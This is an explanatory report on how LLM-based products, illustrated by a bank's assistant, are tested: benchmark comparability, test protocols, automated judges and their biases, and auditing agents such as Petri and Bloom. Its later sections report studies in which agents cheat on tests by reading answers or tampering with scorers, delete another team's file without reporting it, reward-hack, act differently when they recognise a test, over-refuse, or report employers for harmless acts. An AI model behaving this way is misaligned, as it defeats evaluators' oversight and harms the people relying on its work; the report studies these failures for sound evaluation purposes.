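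Written guidance can reach many more companies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines based partly on the pilot. It covers the risks of inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and adversarial prompts. A company first decides which of these matter for its application and sets its own pass marks, since a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry bot. It then tests the whole application as a user would use it, and examines individual components such as the filter or the document search. One method is to run the application with and without a component to see what it contributes.

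Base-model results have a modest role in the kit. A company can use them to help estimate how likely a risk is, and fine-tuning is a reason to raise the estimate. IMDA recommends shared benchmarks for undesirable content but not for biased decisions or data leakage, which depend too much on the application.

### What the bank's assistant could inherit

If the bank hasn't fine-tuned or compressed its model, and the developer has published a thorough evaluation of the same version, the bank could divide the work as follows.

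| Property | What the bank can take from the base model's evaluation | What needs a fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to write malware | Most of the result, if the elicitation was strong | A short check that the bank's documents and tools add nothing relevant |
| Refusing to help with fraud | A rough guide for choosing a model | The same requests with the bank's instructions, documents and tools in place |
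| Quoting the right overdraft fee | Almost nothing | Questions with answers from the bank's documents, and some that the documents don't answer |
| Never recommending an investment | How well the model follows instructions in general | Direct and roundabout requests for advice |
| Freezing the right card | General skill with tools | Requests with missing or false authorisation, checking what the assistant does as well as what it writes |
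| Keeping other customers' balances private | Nothing | Attempts by strangers and by logged-in customers |
| Serving customers in their own languages | Results for the same languages, as a guide | Typical questions in the languages and mixtures that customers use |

The fresh tests don't have to be very large. The Starter Kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If the bank treats fees, investment advice and card freezing as narrow topics, and fraud and privacy as wide ones, it needs between 290 and 550 prompts, not counting repeats in other languages. Most tests in the pilot were about that size.

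The inherited results may be harder to obtain. The bank needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and whether they gave it tools. System cards often omit these details, and without them the bank would have to treat even the malware result as a guess.

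## How can tests be standardised and still measure what matters?

Evaluators can agree on how to run, score and report a test and still tailor the questions to each product, because a question that suits every product usually reveals little about any one of them. A common procedure would also help the bank choose a base model, since it often can't compare the scores that developers publish.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

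SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code, and software checks whether its fix works. AI developers have often put their scores in side-by-side charts, but they ran the test in different ways from one another, and Anthropic changed its own method several times.

| Model | Tasks | How the company ran the test |
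|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 489 | With a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 500 | Without the planning tool, apparently with reasoning off; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 500 | With reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 500 | With reasoning at maximum effort; average of 5 runs |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of 4 runs; OpenAI kept the 477 tasks for later models |
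| Gemini 3 (Google) | 500, apparently | With a command line, a file tool and a submit tool; average of 10 runs |

The missing tasks alone can change the order of two models, because leading models are often only a point or two apart. A model that solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 83.9%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 80.0%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 84.6%, if it solved them. Better tools and more reasoning can also raise a score, whereas averaging 25 runs instead of 5 only makes it more precise.

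Other benchmarks have the same problem. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI reported the model's most common answer out of 64 attempts for o1 but out of 8 for o3. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped this method and given the model tools. Some of these changes probably have innocent causes, such as a technical fault that spoils a few runs just before a launch, but a reader who sees only the chart can't tell which ones do.

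OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after concluding that the benchmark no longer usefully measured programming ability. A common testing procedure would have made the scores comparable, but it wouldn't have kept the benchmark useful.

### What a test protocol has to fix

Two sets of voluntary guidance list the choices that an evaluator should settle and publish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, released a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The document was still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on it for its own guidance, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Between them, they ask evaluators to fix the following:

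- **Purpose.** What the test should measure, what it leaves out, and why the chosen tasks are a fair sample of it.
- **Test items.** Which items to use and how many. The Network suggests exploring ideas on two to five items, tuning the set-up on 70–80% of the items, and saving the other 20–30% for the final score.
- **Prompts.** The exact wording and format, including any instructions about how to answer.
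- **Tools.** What the model can use and whether it can reach the internet. For agents, the protocol also needs a budget and a rule for when to stop.
- **Model and provider.** The exact version and the company that hosts it, because one host may compress a model or let it read less text than another does.
- **Settings.** How much randomness the evaluator allows and how much reasoning the model does. Answers can vary even when the randomness is set to zero.
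- **Safeguards.** Whether they are on or off, and how the evaluator tried to get past them.
- **Runs.** How many times to repeat each item, and how to combine the results.
- **Scoring.** The marking criteria and the grader. An automated judge needs checking against human markers.
- **Records.** Full logs, the version of the test code, and a margin of error for each score.

The rule for combining runs can change what the test measures. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing each task, and the evaluator runs every task five times. The average score will be about 50%. If one success in five attempts counts as a pass, the score rises to 97%, and if all five must succeed, it falls to 3%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could ever write working malware should count a single success as a pass. A customer needs the bank's card-freezing tool to work every time, so requiring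 all five runs to succeed is the most relevant rule for that test.

The Network also considers preregistration best practice. The evaluator writes down the planned experiments and drafts the results report before receiving the model, and gets both approved. This makes it harder to choose a flattering method after seeing the scores, or to leave out an awkward test without anyone noticing.

### What should stay the same

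The protocol can standardise grading while letting prompts vary. The Network wants evaluators to score all models in a comparison with the same criteria and graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. A prompt that works for one model may confuse another, so an evaluator looking for dangerous hacking skills should adapt the prompts to each model and document the changes and their effect on the results.

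That freedom can make a comparison unfair in another way, because the evaluator may spend a week improving the prompts for one model and an afternoon on its rival. Evaluators could limit this by setting the same tuning budget for every model. They could also report two scores for each model, one from a common set-up and one from the best set-up they found for it. A buyer who saw a large difference between the two would know that the model needs careful set-up to perform well.

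Finished products are easier to test consistently in this respect. The bank has already chosen its assistant's instructions, documents and tools, and a customer can't change them. An evaluator testing how well the assistant works should keep these fixed and vary only what a customer might type. Elicitation still matters for security tests, where the evaluator plays an attacker who will try many wordings.

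Scoring is harder to standardise across products than across base models, because banks charge different fees. The tests can still share a scoring rule, for example that an answer is right if it agrees with the bank's current fee list and invents no extra conditions. Each bank would supply its own list. Scores would be roughly comparable, although a bank with simple fees would have an easier test.

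### The cost of making tests comparable

Even with a shared rule, a test that fits one product closely is poorly suited to comparing it with others. A hundred general questions about banking would allow a fair comparison of fifty banks' assistants, but might miss that one assistant always gets the fees wrong for a particular account. Questions about that account would find the fault, but they wouldn't apply to the other forty-nine assistants. The general test therefore gains comparability, but if a bank wants to know whether its own customers get correct answers, it loses construct validity, meaning that it measures this less well.

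NIST is working on both kinds of test. Besides the benchmark guidance, it released a draft framework, NIST AI 200-2, in August 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Two banks could follow the same stages and end up with quite different tests. Such a test would suit a bank deciding whether to launch its assistant, but a buyer choosing between two suppliers' products would still need both to be tested on some of the same questions.

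Automation adds to the problem because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and the best software for recognising them all is another language model, which has weaknesses of its own. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade automatically, so evaluators are tempted to use them even when they don't measure the behaviour that matters. For example, an evaluator could ask the bank's assistant which of four statements counts as investment advice. A correct choice would show that the model knows the rule, but not that it will follow the rule when a worried customer asks three times what to do with her savings.

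The Network warns that automating can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score. It recommends deciding explicitly whether to automate each test, and treating automated tests as a first screen alongside periodic human review. For the bank, a sensible compromise would be to automate the questions about fees and have people read the conversations about investments, at least until they trust an automated judge to do it.

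A test can treat every model identically and still measure the wrong thing. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 frontier models the same 23 hacking tasks and examined every run for cheating. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. One model's pass rate was about five times its rate without cheating, so cheating could distort the ranking as well as the scores.

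The sternest instructions not to cheat, which threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, a security company that has something to gain from showing that tests need auditing, but he had all 1,518 runs individually checked. NIST has also found agents on SWE-bench Verified using information they wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. A protocol therefore has to block these shortcuts, for example by cutting off the internet, and the evaluator has to read some of the logs.

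Even honest scores may not predict how a product performs in use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 runs with 14 models and describes a gap between benchmark results and performance after deployment. An agent that succeeds on average can still get different results when it repeats a task, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. For the card-freezing tool, an evaluator could report both how often attempts succeed and how often repeated attempts agree.

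### Two standard test batteries

Some organisations already run the same tests on many models. AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to requests that could lead to harm, while the Frontier Hazard Tracker covers a wider range of behaviour, including what agents do with tools.

#### AILuminate

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate test in December 2024. Version 1.1 added French in 2025. The test covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy and specialised advice. A full test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts per language, and developers can practise on a separate set. A group of automated judges decides whether each answer breaks the rules for its category.

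The grade depends on how often a system breaks the rules compared with a reference that MLCommons built from small open models. A system is "Good" if its violation rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate, "Very Good" if it is below that range, "Fair" if it is above that range but no more than three times the reference rate, and "Poor" if it is higher still. "Excellent" requires violations on fewer than 0.1% of prompts. For example, if the reference broke the rules on 240 of 12,000 prompts, a chatbot with 150 violations would be "Good", one with 100 "Very Good", and one with 11 "Excellent".

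These grades are easy to understand and let a buyer quickly rule out a base model that often answers harmful requests. But they are relative to other models, so they don't establish how much harm is acceptable. A model graded "Very Good" could still have given 100 bad answers. The overall grade doesn't show whether those were mild lapses in financial advice or instructions for a weapon, so the buyer also needs the results for each category.

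The prompts are also single messages to a chatbot, so they can't test whether the bank's assistant would give in after a long conversation, quote the wrong fee or freeze the wrong card. It might earn a high grade by declining every question that isn't about the bank's accounts. The specialised-advice category comes closest to the bank's ban on recommending investments, but MLCommons wrote it for general chatbots, and a bank's rules may be stricter.

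#### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes and runs the tests itself, and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. Some of the attacks come from public competitions. In one held that November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models' safeguards, and about 157,000 of those attempts succeeded. Competitions like this could provide a steady supply of new test items, which evaluators otherwise find expensive to produce.

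*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

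Among the 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large would help a bank choose a model for an assistant that can act on customers' accounts. But GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and a difference that small would not by itself give the bank a good reason to choose Astra over Sol.

The other scores also need careful interpretation. In the chemical-weapons benchmark, attackers broke through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts, against 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks work nearly every time and others never do, so the true figure could be quite different. A buyer worried about determined attackers would want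 to know the success rate over many attempts as well as for one.

The tracker also can't replace a test of the finished assistant, since its reports cover only models. The reports don't all cover the same tests. Astra's has 16 results and Neon's has 8, so a buyer can compare the two only on the tests they share. Because the questions are private, outside experts can't easily check whether they measure what Gray Swan intends. Letting a few independent reviewers see them in confidence would help.

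NIST has also started a test programme with unseen data, called AITE. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will begin with models that handle both images and text. AITE may eventually give buyers a government-run comparison, but it isn't aimed at products such as the bank's assistant.

### Shared software and records

Evaluators can use existing testing software instead of writing it from scratch for each test. The UK institute's Inspect and the AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot both come with many public benchmarks. The Network recommends such software because it reduces mistakes and makes it easier for another evaluator to repeat a test.

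Inspect also makes it practical to change the prompts while keeping the scoring the same. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a "solver" that determines how the model tackles each item, and a "scorer" that marks the result. An evaluator can replace the solver for each model without changing the dataset or the scorer. A firm testing banks' AI products could use the same scorer for fee questions at every bank and replace the dataset with questions based on each bank's documents.

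Two evaluators can run the same benchmark in the same software, such as Inspect, and still get different results if they choose different reasoning settings or use hosts that serve different versions of a model. To catch differences between hosts, the Network suggests running a small sample first and investigating any large difference from scores that others have published. This check works for base models but not for a new product, which has no published scores.

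Buyers and other evaluators also need to be able to read the records. The Network wants evaluators to keep the model's inputs and outputs, the automated judge's logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. It doesn't prescribe a file format, so two testing firms could follow the guidance fully and still produce records that a buyer would have to convert before comparing them. This is probably one of the easier gaps to close, since people can agree on a format for results without agreeing on what makes a product safe.

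Publishing the full records is harder because they may contain customers' data, hidden test items or instructions for attacking the product. A bank could instead publish a summary with the versions, settings, number of runs and margins of error, and give the complete logs only to an evaluator or regulator. The summary would let readers see whether two scores are comparable, but not check that they are correct.

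### Is it too early to set standards?

Standardising AI tests too early could entrench poor methods. Cotra makes this argument about the risk of humans losing control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She sees value in third-party auditing but thinks much of the discussion is ahead of the science. Companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment benchmarks, but models may score well simply because their training taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

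Her argument is convincing for that risk, but it applies much less to a question about overdraft fees, where the bank knows the right answer. The existing guidance is similarly uneven. The Network mostly covers tests of what a model can do, and leaves out red-teaming, agent tasks and tests of how a model tends to behave. The bank therefore gets more guidance on testing fee questions than on testing whether a stranger could persuade its assistant to freeze somebody's card.

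The usual reply is that a standard can change. The Network recommends giving tests three-part version numbers, such as 1.0.0. A bug fix changes the last number, an addition or adjustment changes the middle one, and a significant redesign changes the first. A buyer who sees scores from versions 1.4.2 and 2.0.0 would know not to compare them directly. Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars since 1997, has similarly revised its crash tests repeatedly, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

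Even with version numbers, organisations that rely on a test may resist changes to it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance. A company that has built its product to pass version 1 will have a reason to oppose version 2, especially if its insurance depends on passing. The body that maintains the standard could reduce this resistance by setting a regular revision schedule before anyone depends on the standard.

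A new version needn't require many extra tests either, since a product could switch to it at its next scheduled retest. But if the product's score then fell, the bank wouldn't know whether the assistant had become worse or the test had become harder. To find out, evaluators would have to run both versions on a sample of products during the changeover.

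## How far can automated judges and testing agents replace experts?

Automated judges can do most of the grading when an evaluator tests an ordinary product, as long as experts write the criteria and grade a sample. Judges save much less work on the strongest models, because a judge may make as many mistakes as the model it grades. Testing agents, which also write and run the test conversations, are good at finding behaviour worth investigating, but their scores depend heavily on which model does the testing.

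### How an automated judge works

Suppose an evaluator has 500 conversations in which customers press the bank's assistant for investment advice, and wants to know how often the assistant gave it. Someone who knows the rules first writes a rubric that defines a failure and settles the borderline cases. For example, explaining what an index fund is might pass, while calling one "a good fit for you" would fail. For each conversation, software then sends the judge a prompt containing the rubric, the conversation, any reference material, and a request for a grade and a short reason.

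People then grade a sample without seeing the judge's grades, and the evaluator compares the two sets of grades. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a representative sample, because a judge that handles easy conversations well may fail on difficult ones.

A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of products, a limitation described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method. Pairing up fifty banks' assistants would take 1,225 comparisons per question. Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments, but the scores may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

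Automated judges work better with coarse grades than with fine ones. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 graded answers out of ten. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's grades separated only three levels of quality. For the bank, "pass", "unsure" and "fail" would probably be enough.

An ordinary automated judge has access only to what the evaluator supplies. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges that also run their own checks before reaching a verdict. To grade how an assistant handled a request to freeze a card, such a judge could look in the account record to see whether the right card was frozen, regardless of what the assistant told the customer.

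### How often judges agree with people

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If 90% of a product's answers are good, a judge that passes every answer will agree with people 90% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's κ or Krippendorff's α, which correct for agreement by chance. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

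Recent results vary by task. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), which covers scripts for automating software work, the best automated judge's agreement with human grades was α = 0.70, compared with 0.82 between two people. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that an automated judge could beat the average human grader on some criteria, but recommends human review for judgements that depend on context.

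A judge that is accurate on average can also be unreliable on some kinds of task. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 94.3% of 194 attempts at web tasks, but on only 84.6% of the attempts on a map site. A judge that is reliable on questions about overdraft fees could be poor on questions about card freezing, so the evaluator should check the judge on each kind of question separately.

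Automated judges may also reach the same grade as people for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5's scores for how models behave under pressure with those of 50 human raters. The scores correlated strongly (0.84), but the two matched only 70% of the time when sorted into pass, borderline and fail. The judge also missed over a third of the good behaviours that most raters noticed, so its written reasons are a poor substitute for reading the conversation.

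### Known biases and their size

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists "reported or expected" sizes for three well-known biases. Newer experiments have measured some of these biases directly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared judges from several model families.

| Bias | Reported or expected size | Recent measurements | Usual remedy |
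|---|---|---|---|
| Position: favouring the first or second answer | 5–15% | 0.02 on average for three Anthropic judges; 0.004 for Kimi K2.5 | Randomise the order |
| Length: favouring longer answers | 10–20% | Below 0.011 for all 21 judges | Adjust for length |
| Self-preference: favouring answers from the same model or family | 10–25% | Mixed; judges don't always favour their own family | Use a judge from another family |

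The recent scores aren't percentages, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Newer judges seem less biased, but the low length-bias scores come from a single rubric. In *Judging the Judges*, most models preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found clear position and length biases in judges that handle images as well as text.

Position bias can't arise when the judge grades one answer at a time. A more relevant problem for the bank is that judges score confident-sounding answers higher, even when they are wrong. Giving the judge the bank's fee list should reduce this, because the judge can check each answer against the list.

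The choice of judge probably matters more than any of these biases. *Reliability without Validity* also tested the judges on JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built because increasingly sophisticated responses need stronger judges. The judges' agreement with the correct verdicts ranged from a κ of 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

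An evaluator can use a biased judge after measuring how far its grades differ from human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a correction that adds two averages:

**Estimated success rate = mean judge score on N answers + mean of (human score − judge score) on n other answers**

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 10,000 answers about fees. On another 300 answers, which people also grade, the judge passes 87% and people pass 81%. The judge's pass rate is six points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80%.

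The correction removes the bias on average, but the estimate is still uncertain because people graded only 300 answers. Its variance, which measures this uncertainty, is:

**Variance = variance of judge scores ÷ N + variance of (human score − judge score) ÷ n**

Suppose a product's true success rate is 80%, and an unbiased judge wrongly fails 5% of all answers and wrongly passes another 5%. The first term is 0.16 ÷ 10,000, or 0.000016. The human and judge scores differ by one point on 10% of answers, equally in each direction, so the second term is 0.10 ÷ 300, or 0.000333. The total variance is about 0.000349. With the 300 human grades alone, it would be 0.16 ÷ 300, or 0.000533. Matching the lower variance without a judge would take about 460 human grades, so the 10,000 automated grades replace about 160 human ones.

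A better version gives the judge less weight when its scores follow the human ones less closely. In this example the best weight is about two-thirds, which makes the 300 human grades as informative as about 550 would be without the judge. The table shows how much this gain depends on the judge, assuming its errors always split evenly.

| Product's success rate | Judge disagrees with people on | 300 human grades are worth, simple formula | With the best weight |
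|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% of answers | about 3,240 | about 3,380 |
| 80% | 10% of answers | about 460 | about 550 |
| 90% | 10% of answers | about 260 | about 370 |

In the last row, the simple formula is worse than ignoring the judge. Neither version is much use for very rare failures, which a sample of 300 may miss altogether.

#### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, corrections of this kind can save at most half of the human grading, however many answers the judge marks. Here the judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with human grades, and the model's is how often it succeeds. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with human grades at least half the time, and that the evaluator picks the answers at random and wants an unbiased estimate.

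For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge makes 100 errors in marking them. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its errors are all false alarms. Only half of the 200 answers it flags are then wrong, and using the judge makes the human grades worth at most 1.8 times their number. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and flags 50 right ones, that multiple falls to about 1.25. The judge's errors are as common as the failures the evaluator wants to count, so people still have to tell the two apart.

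This limit is serious for tests of the newest models, since there may be no better model to judge them. Dorner and colleagues also checked the limit on two public benchmarks. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used.

The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. An evaluator can often run a program to see whether it works. This also helps in evaluating ordinary products. Comparing a fee quoted by a bank's assistant with a fee list is easier than finding the fee in a pile of documents. The bank may also run its assistant on a cheap model while the evaluator uses a better one as the judge. That puts the bank nearer the first row of the table than the last.

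Most tests in Singapore's pilot had only a few hundred cases, which people could grade in a few days. If grading one answer takes three minutes, 300 answers take 15 hours and 10,000 take 500 hours. An automated judge becomes much more useful when the evaluator wants to grade thousands of conversations or has to repeat the test after every update.

A judge's bias can differ between products, so an evaluator can't measure it on one and apply it to the next. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores were closer to human ones for Claude's work than for GPT's. Dorner and colleagues show that such differences can put products in the wrong order. If an evaluator knows only that a judge agrees with people 90% of the time on each product, uncorrected scores can reliably rank only products that differ by more than 20 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad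 Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluators still treat a judge's grades as the truth or adjust them using rules of thumb.

### Building expert criteria into a judge

The human grades also have to come from experts in the subject, and it can be hard to get the same experts twice. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, notes that once researchers lose access to the original experts, they have to repeat the study to extend its results to newer models.

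One answer is to record how experts decide and build that into a judge. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI did this for AI answers about the news. The work had four stages:

1. Senior experts examined real AI answers and explained their judgements in interviews. Forum AI has spent several hundred hours on such interviews across all its subjects.
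2. A small team turned the recurring patterns into written standards, with examples, and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently.
3. Other experts graded a set of answers independently. A senior expert settled their disagreements, which also exposed unclear standards.
4. Engineers adjusted the judge until its grades matched the experts' or stopped improving. They kept the standards fixed, so that nobody could redefine a good answer to suit the judge. Ordinary code handled steps that needed no judgement, such as adding up scores.

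The team then tested the judge on about 100 to 160 new items for each standard. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels that it found.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement between two experts (α) | Judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
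| Neutrality of the answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for a difficult subject, but they don't show that the judge outperformed the experts, because α and F1 measure different things. On political lean, the experts' agreement fell just short of the team's minimum of 0.67, and no judge can settle a question on which qualified people disagree that much.

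Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their expert-guided judge with two AI coding agents, which wrote their own rubrics for source quality. On spotting bad sources, agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.79 for the judge, 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. They conclude that prompt engineering alone can't replace expert reasoning. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the agents got only a minimal description of the task, no expert grades and one round of revision. A fairer comparison would have given the agents the finished standards, and might have shown that the written standards matter much more than the rest of the engineering.

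The judge was also much better at classifying individual sources than at scoring whole answers. The correlation between its overall sourcing scores and the experts' was only 0.37, and a buyer would probably look at the overall score first.

Forum AI has to find new experts and write new standards for each new field, but one set of standards could serve many products in that field. For example, a panel of compliance officers could define investment advice once for fifty banks, and each bank's evaluator would then need people only to grade a sample of answers. The scarce experts would write criteria instead of marking answers, so each hour of their work would cover more products.

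### Agents that write and run the tests

Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools that began at Anthropic, use AI agents to produce the conversations that an automated judge then grades.

#### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how a model behaves in many different situations. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", such as a request to find out whether the model will deceive a customer to close a sale. An auditor model plans the test, plays the customer, makes up the results of any tools the model uses, and can go back to an earlier point to try another approach. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts. Testing one idea takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

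The first release tested 14 models with 111 seeds. It found that some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Few human testers would have thought to try such a scenario. Anthropic called the overall evaluation "very provisional", partly because 111 scenarios leave out many unusual cases.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of seeds to 181. Two auditor models ran every seed, and three judges from different companies scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per tested model. Version 3.0 made the auditor and the tested model separate components and added Dish, an optional extra that runs tests with a product's real instructions and surrounding software. Dish may be the most useful change so far for product testing, because an evaluator could examine something much closer to the bank's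 finished assistant.

#### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. In the first stage, an agent studies a description of the behaviour. The second stage writes scenarios that might provoke it, the third plays them out, and in the fourth a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The team used Bloom to design and generate tests of four behaviours in only a few days, and ran them on 16 models.

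They checked the judges against 40 transcripts that they had graded by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the hand grades, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. The sample is small, and the figures are probably a little high because the team had refined the prompts by studying these two models' mistakes.

In a second, more demanding check, the researchers told models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful, and hid those instructions from the tester and the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as much.

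Other results were less reassuring. When GPT-5 ran the scenarios, it barely brought out the growing cheerfulness that other models brought out easily. As a judge, it often gave the same transcript different scores. In a test of self-preference, changing how much the testing model reasoned also changed how some models ranked. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether an answer is correct or a task complete. Bloom also simulates its tools, so it could show the bank's assistant trying to freeze the wrong card, but not whether the bank's real software would stop it.

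#### Evidence from 2026

Evaluators have started to rely on these tools. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 Petri audits on each version of a model, more than people could have done, and could detect a difference of 0.12 on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.5 was both auditor and judge, so any blind spot it had would have affected both the scenarios and the grades.

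The best evidence on reliability comes from Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to look for "reward hacking", in which a coding agent uses an improper workaround to finish an impossible task. Grok 4.5 scored 4.8 out of 10 for this behaviour when it audited itself, but 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor.

The material the researchers gave the auditor mattered even more. When GPT-5.6 Sol could read transcripts of Grok 4.5 on a related benchmark, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of that benchmark, without transcripts, had much of the same effect. Giving the Grok auditor an open-source codebase for inspiration lowered Grok's score from 4.8 to 1.3. The effect of the transcripts disappeared when they described the same behaviour in different words.

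Slater and colleagues ran only 20 audits for each combination and didn't compare the scores with human judgements, so the exact numbers are uncertain. But differences this large make a single Petri score nearly meaningless without knowing the full set-up. The correction formula wouldn't help much, because it fixes grading errors, and here the auditors were creating different tests. Transcripts of real misbehaviour are still useful, because a person can read and check them.

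Automated audits can also fail because a model refuses the work or its provider blocks it. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked some of the audits as a possible cybersecurity risk, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused so often as a judge that the researchers replaced it. Audits can also be unrealistic, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Petri's coding audits passed for real use only 4.6% of the time, or 32.8% when the auditor had material from real products.

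People still have to decide what to look for. Both tools start from a human's description of a behaviour, and METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models invented for them. A compliance officer at the bank could write twenty seeds about customers who want investment advice, let an agent turn them into a thousand conversations, and read the worst fifty. That would probably find more faults than the officer could alone in the same time, but it wouldn't give a trustworthy failure rate.

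### When a developer's model grades its rivals

In Petri's first results, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. There is no evidence that Anthropic designed the test to favor its model, but a rival would have good reason to ask whether it did. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Petri's judges are often built on the same models it tests and may inherit their biases.

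The measurements above give mixed evidence on self-preference. Naming the model behind an answer can make this bias worse. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own, or as another model's, biases the verdict. Evaluators can easily remove the names, but a judge may still recognise a familiar style.

Using judges from several companies is a better safeguard. When Petri 2.0 did this, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well, ahead of the other models. Judges on a panel can still share a bias, for example if they all give higher scores to the same cautious tone, so people should grade some transcripts from each developer's models.

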